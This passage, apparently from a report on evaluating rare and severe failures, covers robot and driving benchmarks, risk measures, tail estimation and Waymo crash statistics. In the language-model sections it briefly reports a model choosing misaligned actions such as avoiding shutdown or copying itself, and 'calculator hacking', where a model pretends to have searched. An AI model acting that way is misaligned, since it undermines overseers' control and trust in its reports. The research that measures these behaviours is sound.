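Most robot controllers are trained with no safety budget. SafeVLA-Bench, the test suite by Fan and colleagues that was the source of the 201-newton push and the 500-newton blow, checks such controllers against eight families of safety rules. The rules cover contact force, tilting of held objects, disturbance of nearby objects and similar faults. The researchers tested 24 controllers in simulation, on tabletop tasks, kitchen tasks or both.

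Fifteen of the tabletop controllers completed more than 90% of their tasks, but each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchens, each controller broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful runs. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest kitchen success rate, 81.9%, but ranked sixth of nine on safety rate.

The picture changed once Fan and colleagues scored how deep the violations were. Successful but unsafe runs made up 25.1% of kitchen runs and 17.9% of tabletop runs, so the kitchens look worse. But runs with the maximum severity score made up 4.5% in the kitchens and 7.1% on the tabletop. (Any run in which the arm hits itself, however gently, also gets the maximum score.)

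Fan and colleagues also point to the controller π0, which had the lowest share of unsafe successes in the kitchens but the worst severity index. That contrast is weaker than it sounds because π0 completed only a third of its tasks, so it had few successes that could be unsafe. The table counts all unsafe runs for the four controllers that faced identical kitchen tests and gives the average severity of an unsafe run, calculated as in the previous section.

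| Controller | Tasks completed | Unsafe successes | All unsafe runs | Severity index | Severity per unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 12.3% | 55.9% | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 19.8% | 48.8% | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 26.3% | 59.3% | 0.268 | 0.45 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 24.0% | 46.9% | 0.222 | 0.47 |

Counted this way, π0 is the second most often unsafe of the four, so its bad severity index is less surprising. The rankings by frequency and severity still differ at both ends of the table. GR00T-N1.5 breaks rules most often, but its violations are less deep than π0's. At the other end, π0.5 has shallower violations than RLDX-1, which breaks rules least often.

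The share of runs counted as unsafe depends heavily on the limits. Lowering the force limit from 200 to 100 newtons raises the unsafe share from 22% to 39% on the tabletop and from 51% to 74% in the kitchens. Raising the limit to 500 newtons reduces the share to 13% on the tabletop and 23% in the kitchens. Fan and colleagues took their limits from safety standards and hardware specifications, so they at least did not tune them to the controllers' results. The controllers' ranking changed less than the percentages did, and the ranking by severity index was the most stable.

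The simulated forces are uncertain too. The typical tabletop violation of the force limit lasted one control step, a twentieth of a second, and the simulator smooths such brief impacts. When the researchers required two consecutive steps above the limit, 64% of the tabletop violations and 30% of the kitchen ones disappeared. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, so the problem also occurs outside simulation.

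Fan and colleagues then used their safe and unsafe labels to retrain π0.5 on one group of tabletop tasks. They built 607 pairs of successful runs from the same starting positions and trained the controller to prefer the better run in each pair. Averaged over three training runs, the share of unsafe runs fell from 15.0% to 9.2%, with a small loss of task success. The severity index fell from 0.107 to 0.060, or from about 0.71 to 0.65 per unsafe run. Most of the gain came from fewer violations, and the remaining ones were nearly as severe as before.

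### When a driving model fails and how badly

The driving study *When and How Severely* tested one model, Alpamayo R1, which plans a path from camera images and writes a short explanation of its decision. The researchers ran it on 1,996 real driving clips under each of eight disturbances, for a total of 15,968 tests. The disturbances were four levels of image noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening.

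The researchers defined the onset of failure as the noise level where the average path error grows by more than 15%. They measured severity only in the 5,443 tests where the disturbance changed the model's explanation, because the path moved about five times as far in those. They used statistical clustering to sort these tests into six bands by how far the path had moved, and they call the top two severe.

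The average shift was not enough to show how often a disturbance caused severe cases. Heavy noise and brightening moved the path by similar amounts, 23.3 and 21.0 metres on a measure that combines 64 points along the path, but 7.5% of the heavy-noise cases were severe, compared with 4.9% of the brightening cases.

The table gives the results by driving situation. The last column is the severe share multiplied by how often the explanation changed, so it is a share of all tests.

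| Situation | Clips | Highest noise level within the error budget (95% interval) | Severe share of changed explanations | Severe share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 7 | 30 (30–70) | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% | 1.9% |
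| Stop signal | 302 | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The paper concludes that a safety specification needs both numbers for each situation. Its severity results support this better than its noise thresholds do. The intervals for the thresholds overlap almost completely, and the highest noise level tested was 70. The error budget is also a percentage of the model's error on clean images, which was 1.31 metres in lane keeping and 2.47 metres at stop signals. A 15% budget therefore permits 20 centimetres of extra error in lane keeping and 37 at stop signals, which makes stop signals look more tolerant of noise.

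The paper also describes failures at intersections and stop signals as rare but large. The failures were large, but they were not rare if a changed explanation counts as a failure. By the paper's own counts, the explanation changed in 36% of intersection tests and 25% of stop-signal tests, compared with 26% of lane-keeping tests. The study has no collision data, so it uses a large shift in the path as a proxy for harm.

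A smaller experiment in simulated motorway merging seems to show another conflict between averages and peaks, but its numbers do not add up. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, compared four versions of a driving controller as traffic conditions kept changing. One version had the lowest average violation rate in the 1,000 steps after a change, 4.4%, and another had the lowest peak rate over any 1,000 steps, about 3.4%. For that second version, however, the reported average after a change is 5.1%. An average over some 1,000-step windows cannot exceed the maximum over all of them, so the table and the definitions can't both be right. (The paper's "tail" metric is unrelated to worst runs. It covers a later period after each change.)

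### Do different metrics find the same dangerous cases?

Vehicle researchers had found disagreement between metrics well before these studies. In 2023, Singh and colleagues compared 33 vehicle metrics, some dating back to 1967, and found an average agreement of 0.65. Agreement was higher in more dangerous situations. For yes-or-no metrics, it averaged 0.73 on ordinary highway driving and 0.92 on crashes and near misses.

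The metrics agreed on most individual moments but not on which vehicle was worst. Among five test cars in the crash and near-miss data, car 7 was worst by collision rate, car 5 by the number of moments with too little time to collision, and car 6 by a statistical estimate of the chance of leaving a safe state. Agreement can be high even when metrics flag different moments, because most moments are not flagged at all. If two metrics each flag 4% of moments and never the same ones, they still agree on the other 92%.

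Some disagreement comes from whether a metric adds up harm or records its peak. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score the mistakes of a car's vision system by the avoiding action they would require. For a phantom object, they add up the needless braking. In one recording, a phantom stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking required was gentle, at most 1.6 metres per second squared, so a peak would understate the error, but the total came to 26 kilometres per hour of lost speed. For a real object that the system misses, where a sum would understate a brief emergency, they take the hardest braking needed at any instant.

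Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tested whether a metric identifies the same hard scenes for different driving systems. They compared the worst 10% of 151 unusual traffic scenes for each of two planners, Poutine and RAP. The two lists shared 56% of their scenes when ranked by distance from an expert driver's path, and 25% when ranked by a score based on human ratings. In the researchers' own method, people judge whether the planner's path adds a threat that the expert's path avoids. Of the scenes flagged this way for RAP, 73% were also flagged for Poutine. The researchers conclude that their method finds hard cases more reliably.

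The comparison favors the threat labels because they flag far more scenes than a worst-10% list does. They flagged 80 of the 151 scenes for Poutine, so about 53% of the scenes they flagged for RAP would be on Poutine's list by chance. For a worst-10% list, the chance figure is about 11%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, distance from the expert scores about 0.51, the threat labels 0.43 and the human ratings 0.16. The human ratings therefore still show weak overlap after correcting for chance, but the threat labels no longer do better than plain distance.

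Their evidence that the metrics conflict is stronger. Among scenes with the best human ratings, 40% contained an added threat. In one such scene, the path with a perfect rating failed to yield to a cyclist, although the expert driver had yielded. The metrics also ranked the planners in opposite orders. Poutine stayed closest to the expert's path, at 2.44 metres on average, but added a threat in 65% of scenes. RAP strayed furthest, at 2.62 metres, but added a threat in fewer scenes (51%).

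## Which measure of the worst runs is sound, and how much data does it need?

Evaluators usually measure the worst runs with the maximum run cost, VaR, CVaR, or the mean plus a multiple of the variance. VaR and mean-plus-variance can rate a clearly more dangerous system as safer. The maximum and CVaR avoid that mistake, but both depend on rare runs that a short test may not include.

### Six axioms for robots

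Majumdar and Pavone took six axioms from finance that they think any measure of a robot's risk should satisfy. They express all costs in money and imagine an agency that certifies robots. The risk $\rho(C)$ of a robot with random cost $C$ is the deposit the agency would demand.

| Axiom | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $C \le C'$ in every situation, then $\rho(C) \le \rho(C')$ | A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain never needs a larger deposit |
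| Translation invariance | $\rho(C + c) = \rho(C) + c$ for a fixed $c$ | A toll of $5 on every trip adds $5 to the deposit |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\beta C) = \beta\rho(C)$ for $\beta \ge 0$ | Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by 100 |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(C + C') \le \rho(C) + \rho(C')$ | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |
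| Comonotone additivity | $\rho(C + C') = \rho(C) + \rho(C')$ if the two costs rise and fall together | Two robots that always fail on the same days get no discount |
| Law invariance | If $C$ and $C'$ have the same distribution, then $\rho(C) = \rho(C')$ | If sun and rain are equally likely, costs of $1 in sun and $10 in rain need the same deposit as the reverse |

The next table shows which axioms each measure breaks. "Maximum" means the worst cost that could occur, whether or not a test has produced it.

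| Measure | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|
| Mean, CVaR, maximum | none |
| VaR | subadditivity |
| Mean plus variance | monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |

Majumdar and Pavone say that mean-plus-variance satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a fixed toll to every run raises the mean by the toll and leaves the variance unchanged.

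### How VaR and variance mislead

Suppose a robot crosses a road and passes a loading dock on every delivery. Each hazard independently has a 4% chance of causing a cost of 100. For either hazard alone, fewer than 5% of runs cost anything, so VaR at 0.05 (the "95% VaR" of finance) is 0. The chance that at least one of them strikes is

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%,$$

which is above 5%, so VaR for the whole delivery is 100. A developer who tested the crossing and the dock separately would add zero to zero and conclude that the delivery was safe.

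CVaR at 0.05 doesn't have this problem. Each hazard alone has a CVaR of 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80, and the two together have a CVaR of about 103, below the sum of 160.

VaR is also unaffected by how bad the runs beyond its threshold are. If an accident at the crossing had a cost of a million instead of 100, VaR for the crossing would still be 0. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, two controllers each have three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first controller's costs are 1, 2 and 3, and the second's are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. At a level of 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so an evaluator who relied on VaR would choose the second.

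VaR is adequate when every breach is equally bad, because requiring VaR at level $\alpha$ to stay within a limit just means requiring that no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs exceed that limit. But banks face losses of very different sizes. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, changed its market risk guidelines from VaR to CVaR.

Mean-plus-variance can penalize a system for its good runs. Suppose two controllers face the same four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and is sometimes better, but it gets a worse score of 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, compared with 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375 for the second. Its lower cost on the first disturbance raises the variance by more than it lowers the mean.

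Replacing the variance with the standard deviation restores positive homogeneity and subadditivity, but the two scores, now 3.62 and 3.58, are still in the wrong order. Some of the stricter training constraints that Tetteh and Fleming tried used the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation as a proxy for the tail.

### Why the axioms do not choose α

These measures differ in how much weight they give to each part of the distribution. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with a family called distortion risk measures. For costs that are never negative, every member of the family has the form

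$$\rho(C) = \int_0^\infty g\big(P[C > x]\big)\,dx,$$

where $g$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The mean uses $g(u) = u$, which leaves the probabilities alone. CVaR uses $g(u) = \min(u/\alpha, 1)$, and putting that into the formula gives the cut-off area under the curve that separated systems A and B earlier. VaR uses a step, with $g = 0$ up to $\alpha$ and $g = 1$ above it.

The slope of $g$ at $u$ is the weight given to a run when a share $u$ of runs are worse. If $g$ is concave, its slope never increases with $u$, so a worse run never gets less weight than a milder one. A distortion measure is "coherent", which in finance means that it satisfies the first four axioms, exactly when $g$ is concave. VaR's step is not concave, because it gives no weight to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs and all the weight to a single point just below them.

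Majumdar and Pavone quote a theorem that a measure satisfies all six axioms exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The mean (CVaR at 1) and the maximum are the two extremes. The axioms therefore exclude VaR and mean-plus-variance, but they do not determine $\alpha$. The choice of $\alpha$ can reverse a ranking, as it did on PointGoal2. An evaluator should fix $\alpha$ before seeing any results, since otherwise a developer can pick the level that favors its own system.

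Some measures in this class have no sharp cut-off. The Wang transform uses

$$g(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \eta\big), \qquad \eta \ge 0,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\eta = 1$, a 1% chance counts as about 9% and a 20% chance as about 56%. System A, with a cost of 10 in 20% of runs, then scores 5.6, and system B, with a cost of 150 in 1% of runs, scores 13.9. At $\eta = 0$ the measure is the plain mean and B wins. The evaluator still has to pick a number, but every run now contributes to the score.

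### The maximum grows with testing

The worst possible cost satisfies every axiom, but an evaluator only ever sees the worst cost so far. Suppose run costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, in which large costs become steadily rarer. The expected maximum of $n$ runs is

$$10\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n\right),$$

or about 52 for 100 runs, 75 for 1,000 and 98 for 10,000. CVaR at 0.1 for this distribution is 33 however long the test lasts. A company that tests more will usually record a worse maximum with exactly the same robot, so maxima are comparable only between tests of equal length.

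### Objections to the axioms

Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit every task. They justify subadditivity by diversification, since if one robot fails, another may make up for it. But a humanoid robot that must stay upright and look at a target may have a separate cost for failing at each. It can't do one task without the other, so the sum of the separate risks has no clear meaning. They leave open whether to drop or replace the two axioms for such low-level control.

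They justify positive homogeneity by arguing that multiplying every cost by the same factor only changes the units. That is true when converting dollars to cents, but if every real loss became 100 times larger, the operator might go bankrupt, and an agency could reasonably demand more than 100 times the deposit. Comparing deposits also requires expressing injuries in money, which is awkward.

Law invariance leaves out when the harm happens. If one robot fails only in rain and another fails just as often but at random, the axiom gives them equal risk, even though the operator of the first can prevent failures by keeping it indoors on wet days.

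Another problem with CVaR is that a plan can fail a safety limit at the start of a run even though it is sure to pass once the robot learns more. Suppose a delivery route includes a bridge that is equally likely to be open or closed, and CVaR at 2/3, the average loss over the worst two thirds of outcomes, must not exceed 20. If the bridge is open, the loss is always 20. If it is closed, the loss is 30, 10 or 0 with equal chances, and the worst two thirds average 20, so the plan passes in either case. Before the robot knows whether the bridge is open, the six equally likely losses are 30, 20, 20, 20, 10 and 0. The worst four average 22.5, so the plan fails.

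Majumdar and Pavone, who discuss a similar case, recommend applying the risk measure step by step, to each step's cost plus the risk that remains after it. This removes the contradiction, but they concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret than the CVaR of a total cost. The problem matters mainly for planning, because no decisions remain to contradict each other when an evaluator compares finished runs.

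### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% upper limit on $p$, an evaluator finds the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

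$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The simulated HalfCheetah body, which was safe in all 200 runs, could still exceed its budget in 1.5% of runs. One failure in $n$ runs raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

Short tests usually miss rare failures. If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 runs is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. The evaluator would need nearly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

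The same arithmetic applies to much larger tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) has an unreleased language model write the next reply in past user conversations. It warns that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among 1 million simulated ones. The chance of missing it is again about 90%. For new kinds of misbehavior, the paper sets a detection threshold of about 0.003%, which is the rule-of-three limit for 100,000 conversations.

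CVaR needs more data than a failure rate because it also depends on how bad the failures are. With 100 runs, the estimate of CVaR at 0.01 is just the cost of the worst run. Small samples also tend to underestimate CVaR. Suppose each delivery by the campus robot independently has a 10% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing, so that the true CVaR at 0.1 is 100. A test of 100 deliveries with seven bad ones gives an estimate of 70. A test with thirteen bad ones gives 100, because the average of the worst ten cannot exceed 100. Over many such tests, the estimate averages about 88.

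### 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a run, they asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's rate was no higher:

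$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet is now far larger, but it collects its miles while already carrying passengers. Assessing less severe events takes much less driving. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles are enough.

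The 275 million miles are a minimum, and few fleets would complete them without a death on the first attempt. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have an average of three deaths over that distance and only a 5% chance of none. To have an 80% chance of no deaths, a fleet would have to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers.

Once deaths occur, the evaluator has to estimate a rate, which takes far more driving. A count of $x$ independent events has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{x}$, so its relative margin of error at 95% confidence is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. A 20% margin therefore requires $x = (1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, observing that many would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

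Both results depend on the benchmark death rate and on the assumption that deaths are independent events. The benchmark of 1.09 includes motorcyclists, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the overall figure, so leaving them out would raise the required mileage. Deaths are not fully independent, because one crash can kill several people. If the software is updated during those years, the early miles may no longer count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish that driverless cars are safe and that developers need other methods.

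### Extrapolating from close calls to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events worse than any in the data. Its main result for this purpose is that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold nearly follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. An analyst can fit such a curve to moderately bad events and extend it to much worse ones.

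*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) used the method to predict crashes at road intersections.

1. For each close encounter, record the shortest time to collision, meaning the seconds left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed.
2. Put a minus sign in front of it, so that larger values are more dangerous and 0 is a crash.
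3. Choose a threshold $u$, such as −1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters above it.
4. Fit the curve's scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ to the amounts by which these encounters exceed $u$.
5. Calculate the chance that such an encounter reaches 0:

$$R = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{0-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

6. Multiply $R$ by the number of such encounters in a year.

The answer depends strongly on the shape. Suppose an intersection has 1,000 encounters a year with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, and $\sigma$ is 0.3 seconds.

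| Shape $\xi$ | Chance that an encounter becomes a crash | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 17 |

With 100 encounters above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish between the values of $\xi$ in neighboring rows. At $\xi = -0.2$, the fitted curve ends exactly at a crash, so the predicted probability of a crash is zero.

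Other assumptions can fail too. If the threshold is too low, ordinary traffic affects the curve, while a threshold that is too high leaves few encounters. The encounters should also be independent and come from similar conditions, unlike a mix of rush-hour and midnight traffic. The largest assumption is that a crash is a more extreme version of a close call. A driver who never sees the other car may behave differently from one who brakes late, and whether near misses predict crashes is a separate empirical question.

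Liu and colleagues tested their crash predictions against police records for 2021–2023 at five intersections in Leeds. They simulated each intersection with a traditional rule-based traffic model and with a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. Predictions based on close calls in the machine-learning model were in line with the records. The rule-based model gave no meaningful predictions, probably because the researchers had not tuned it to the intersections. Predictions based on the machine-learning model's simulated crashes were also poor. The model had apparently learned to simulate realistic close calls from its training data, which contained very few crashes.

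The agreement with real crashes is encouraging but not a demanding test. An intersection with three crashes in three years is statistically consistent with any true rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 a year, so quite different predictions could all count as correct.

Researchers have also applied the theory to data from driverless cars' own sensors. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes how Anis and colleagues estimated crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They used a generalized extreme value distribution, the curve used in the theory's other main approach, block maxima. This approach takes the most dangerous moment in each stretch of time instead of every moment above a threshold, as *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, explains. It suits a continuous record from a single vehicle,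 but it also includes the most dangerous moment from each quiet stretch, which may not be dangerous at all.

### Forecasting rare behavior by language models

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly extrapolated a tail. For each of a few hundred test queries, they measured the probability $p$ that the model would show a particular bad behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the score that only one query in 10,000 or 90,000 would reach.

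With 100 to 1,000 test queries, the forecast of the highest probability in the larger set was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a normal curve fitted to all the scores. Ordinary queries determine most of that curve's shape and carry little information about the extreme ones.

The researchers also forecast how many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the test had led to such a choice, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts based on the normal curve.

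This is weaker evidence about agents that act on their own, since the model was answering multiple-choice questions. Each forecast also rests on ten scores, so another sample of queries could change it considerably. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the fitted line may no longer apply if users start asking for different things.

### Making failures common in simulation

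Importance sampling takes a more direct route. The evaluator changes the simulator so that failures happen often, then reduces the weight of each failure to correct for the change. If $p(y)$ is the probability of run $y$ in the original simulator and $q(y)$ its probability in the altered one, the estimated failure rate from $N$ altered runs is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i),$$

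where $\Phi$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road on one simulated trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian on 5% of those trips. The true failure rate is one in 200,000 trips. The evaluator changes the simulator so that a pedestrian steps out on one trip in ten. Among 1,000 trips, about 100 will include a pedestrian and about five will end in a collision. Each collision gets a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/10) = 0.001, so the estimate is 5 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 200,000. Ordinary sampling would need an average of 200,000 trips to produce one collision.

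The method becomes unreliable when the altered simulator too rarely produces some other kind of failure. Suppose low sun also blinds the car on one trip in 50,000 and always causes a crash. The total failure rate is now five in 200,000. If the altered simulator happens to make low sun ten times rarer, a test of 1,000 trips will almost never include it, and the estimate will usually be five times too low. If a test does include one such trip, that trip has a weight of 10, and the estimate is about 400 times too high.

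The usual warning signs may not appear. Evaluators often check the "effective sample size", which falls when a few runs have much larger weights than the rest. In the typical test above, every collision has the same weight, so the check finds no problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this measure can stay high even when the samples entirely miss an important kind of failure.

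They developed a version of importance sampling for language models, in which the "altered simulator" is a copy of the model with its weights changed to make the rare event likely. The correction multiplies the ratios for successive tokens (pieces of text), so small differences compound over long outputs. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 tokens gives a factor of about 117. Training therefore includes a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original.

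The researchers compared the method's estimates with independently calculated probabilities for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the simplest events, with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. It was still imprecise, since with 128 samples from the smaller model, GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Most of the events were harmless stand-ins, such as the appearance of a particular word, because checking a one-in-a-billion event by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion runs.

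Earlier in the year, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful outputs by steering a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it. Yang and colleagues say this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples for outputs with a probability of around one in 10,000. They also point out that it needs examples of the harmful output, which are hard to get when the output is very rare.

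Subset simulation reaches rare failures in stages. An evaluator runs 1,000 trips, keeps the 100 most dangerous, and generates new trips by making small changes to them, accepting only those at least as dangerous as the mildest of the 100. Each stage has a conditional probability of one in ten, so four stages reach events with a probability of $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. The method requires a danger score that rises gradually towards failure. If failures come without warning, or lie far from the dangerous trips the evaluator kept, small changes may never reach them.

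In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often 12 language models produce extremely long answers and how often ten of them repeat themselves endlessly. An estimate took as few as 200 queries. But they generated the prompts artificially, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently. They present the results as a controlled comparison between models and caution against reading them as failure rates in real use.

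Reweighting cannot correct a simulator that behaves differently from the world. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Their simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have fixed. The Leeds traffic simulator has a similar weakness because it produced realistic close calls but unrealistic crashes. Importance sampling would produce simulated crashes quickly, but it would give a precise estimate of the simulator's crash rate rather than the real one.

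## How do driverless-car reports combine crash rates with severity?

Data from real roads avoids the problem of an unrealistic simulator, but it includes crashes of every severity, from a scraped bumper to a death. The US federal government collects reports of driverless-car crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the largest operator, also publishes its mileage, so its crash rates can be calculated.

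### What operators must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the terms of the current version, the third amendment, which took effect in June 2025. The order covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before. The operator has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Other crashes with property damage go into a monthly report, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car hit the other vehicle.

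The order therefore sorts crashes into two rough tiers of severity, but its reports alone can't be used to compare crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies need not disclose how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. For example, a fleet that reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles would have a lower crash rate (2 per million miles) than a fleet that reports 10 crashes over 1 million miles (10 per million miles).

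In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage reporting to the order. It regards the reports as an early warning of defects, not as a basis for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation.

The 2025 amendment also ended researchers' comparisons of driverless and human rates for all crashes, however minor. If another driver lightly hits a driverless car and does $500 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it, but it must report the same damage if the driverless car hits the other vehicle. No set of human crash data follows this rule, so Waymo stopped making the comparison. Crashes with injuries or airbag deployments must still be reported, regardless of which vehicle hit the other.

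### Waymo's safety hub

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on a web page it calls a safety hub. A table on the page gives crashes per million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Benchmark corrected for unreported crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | yes |
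| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | no |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | no |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | no |

The outcomes overlap, so a fatal crash counts in the first row as well as the last. Waymo combines serious injuries with deaths because a row for serious injuries alone would make a car look safer if its worst crashes killed people instead of injuring them. The table has no row for deaths alone because Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically useful comparison, as one would expect from Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation.

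Waymo builds the human benchmark in four steps.

1. It takes police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, but there has been only one crash in 200 miles. A comparison with the second figure would make a driverless fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.
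3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crowded districts tend to have more crashes.
4. For the any-injury outcome, it allows for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates never reach the police. Dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%.

The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. That is the right comparison for estimating how Waymo changes safety on today's roads, but a sober driver of a new car would need a stricter benchmark. Newer cars alone do not seem to explain much of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

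The hub also gives 95% confidence intervals, which treat crashes as independent events. Because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's own crash counts. The intervals reflect only chance variation, not errors in the benchmark.

Some of the largest reductions on the hub are based on very little driving. In Atlanta the reduction in serious crashes is 100%, but Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. The same 100% reduction in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence, because human drivers would be expected to have about ten serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove there.

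### Three serious crashes among 183

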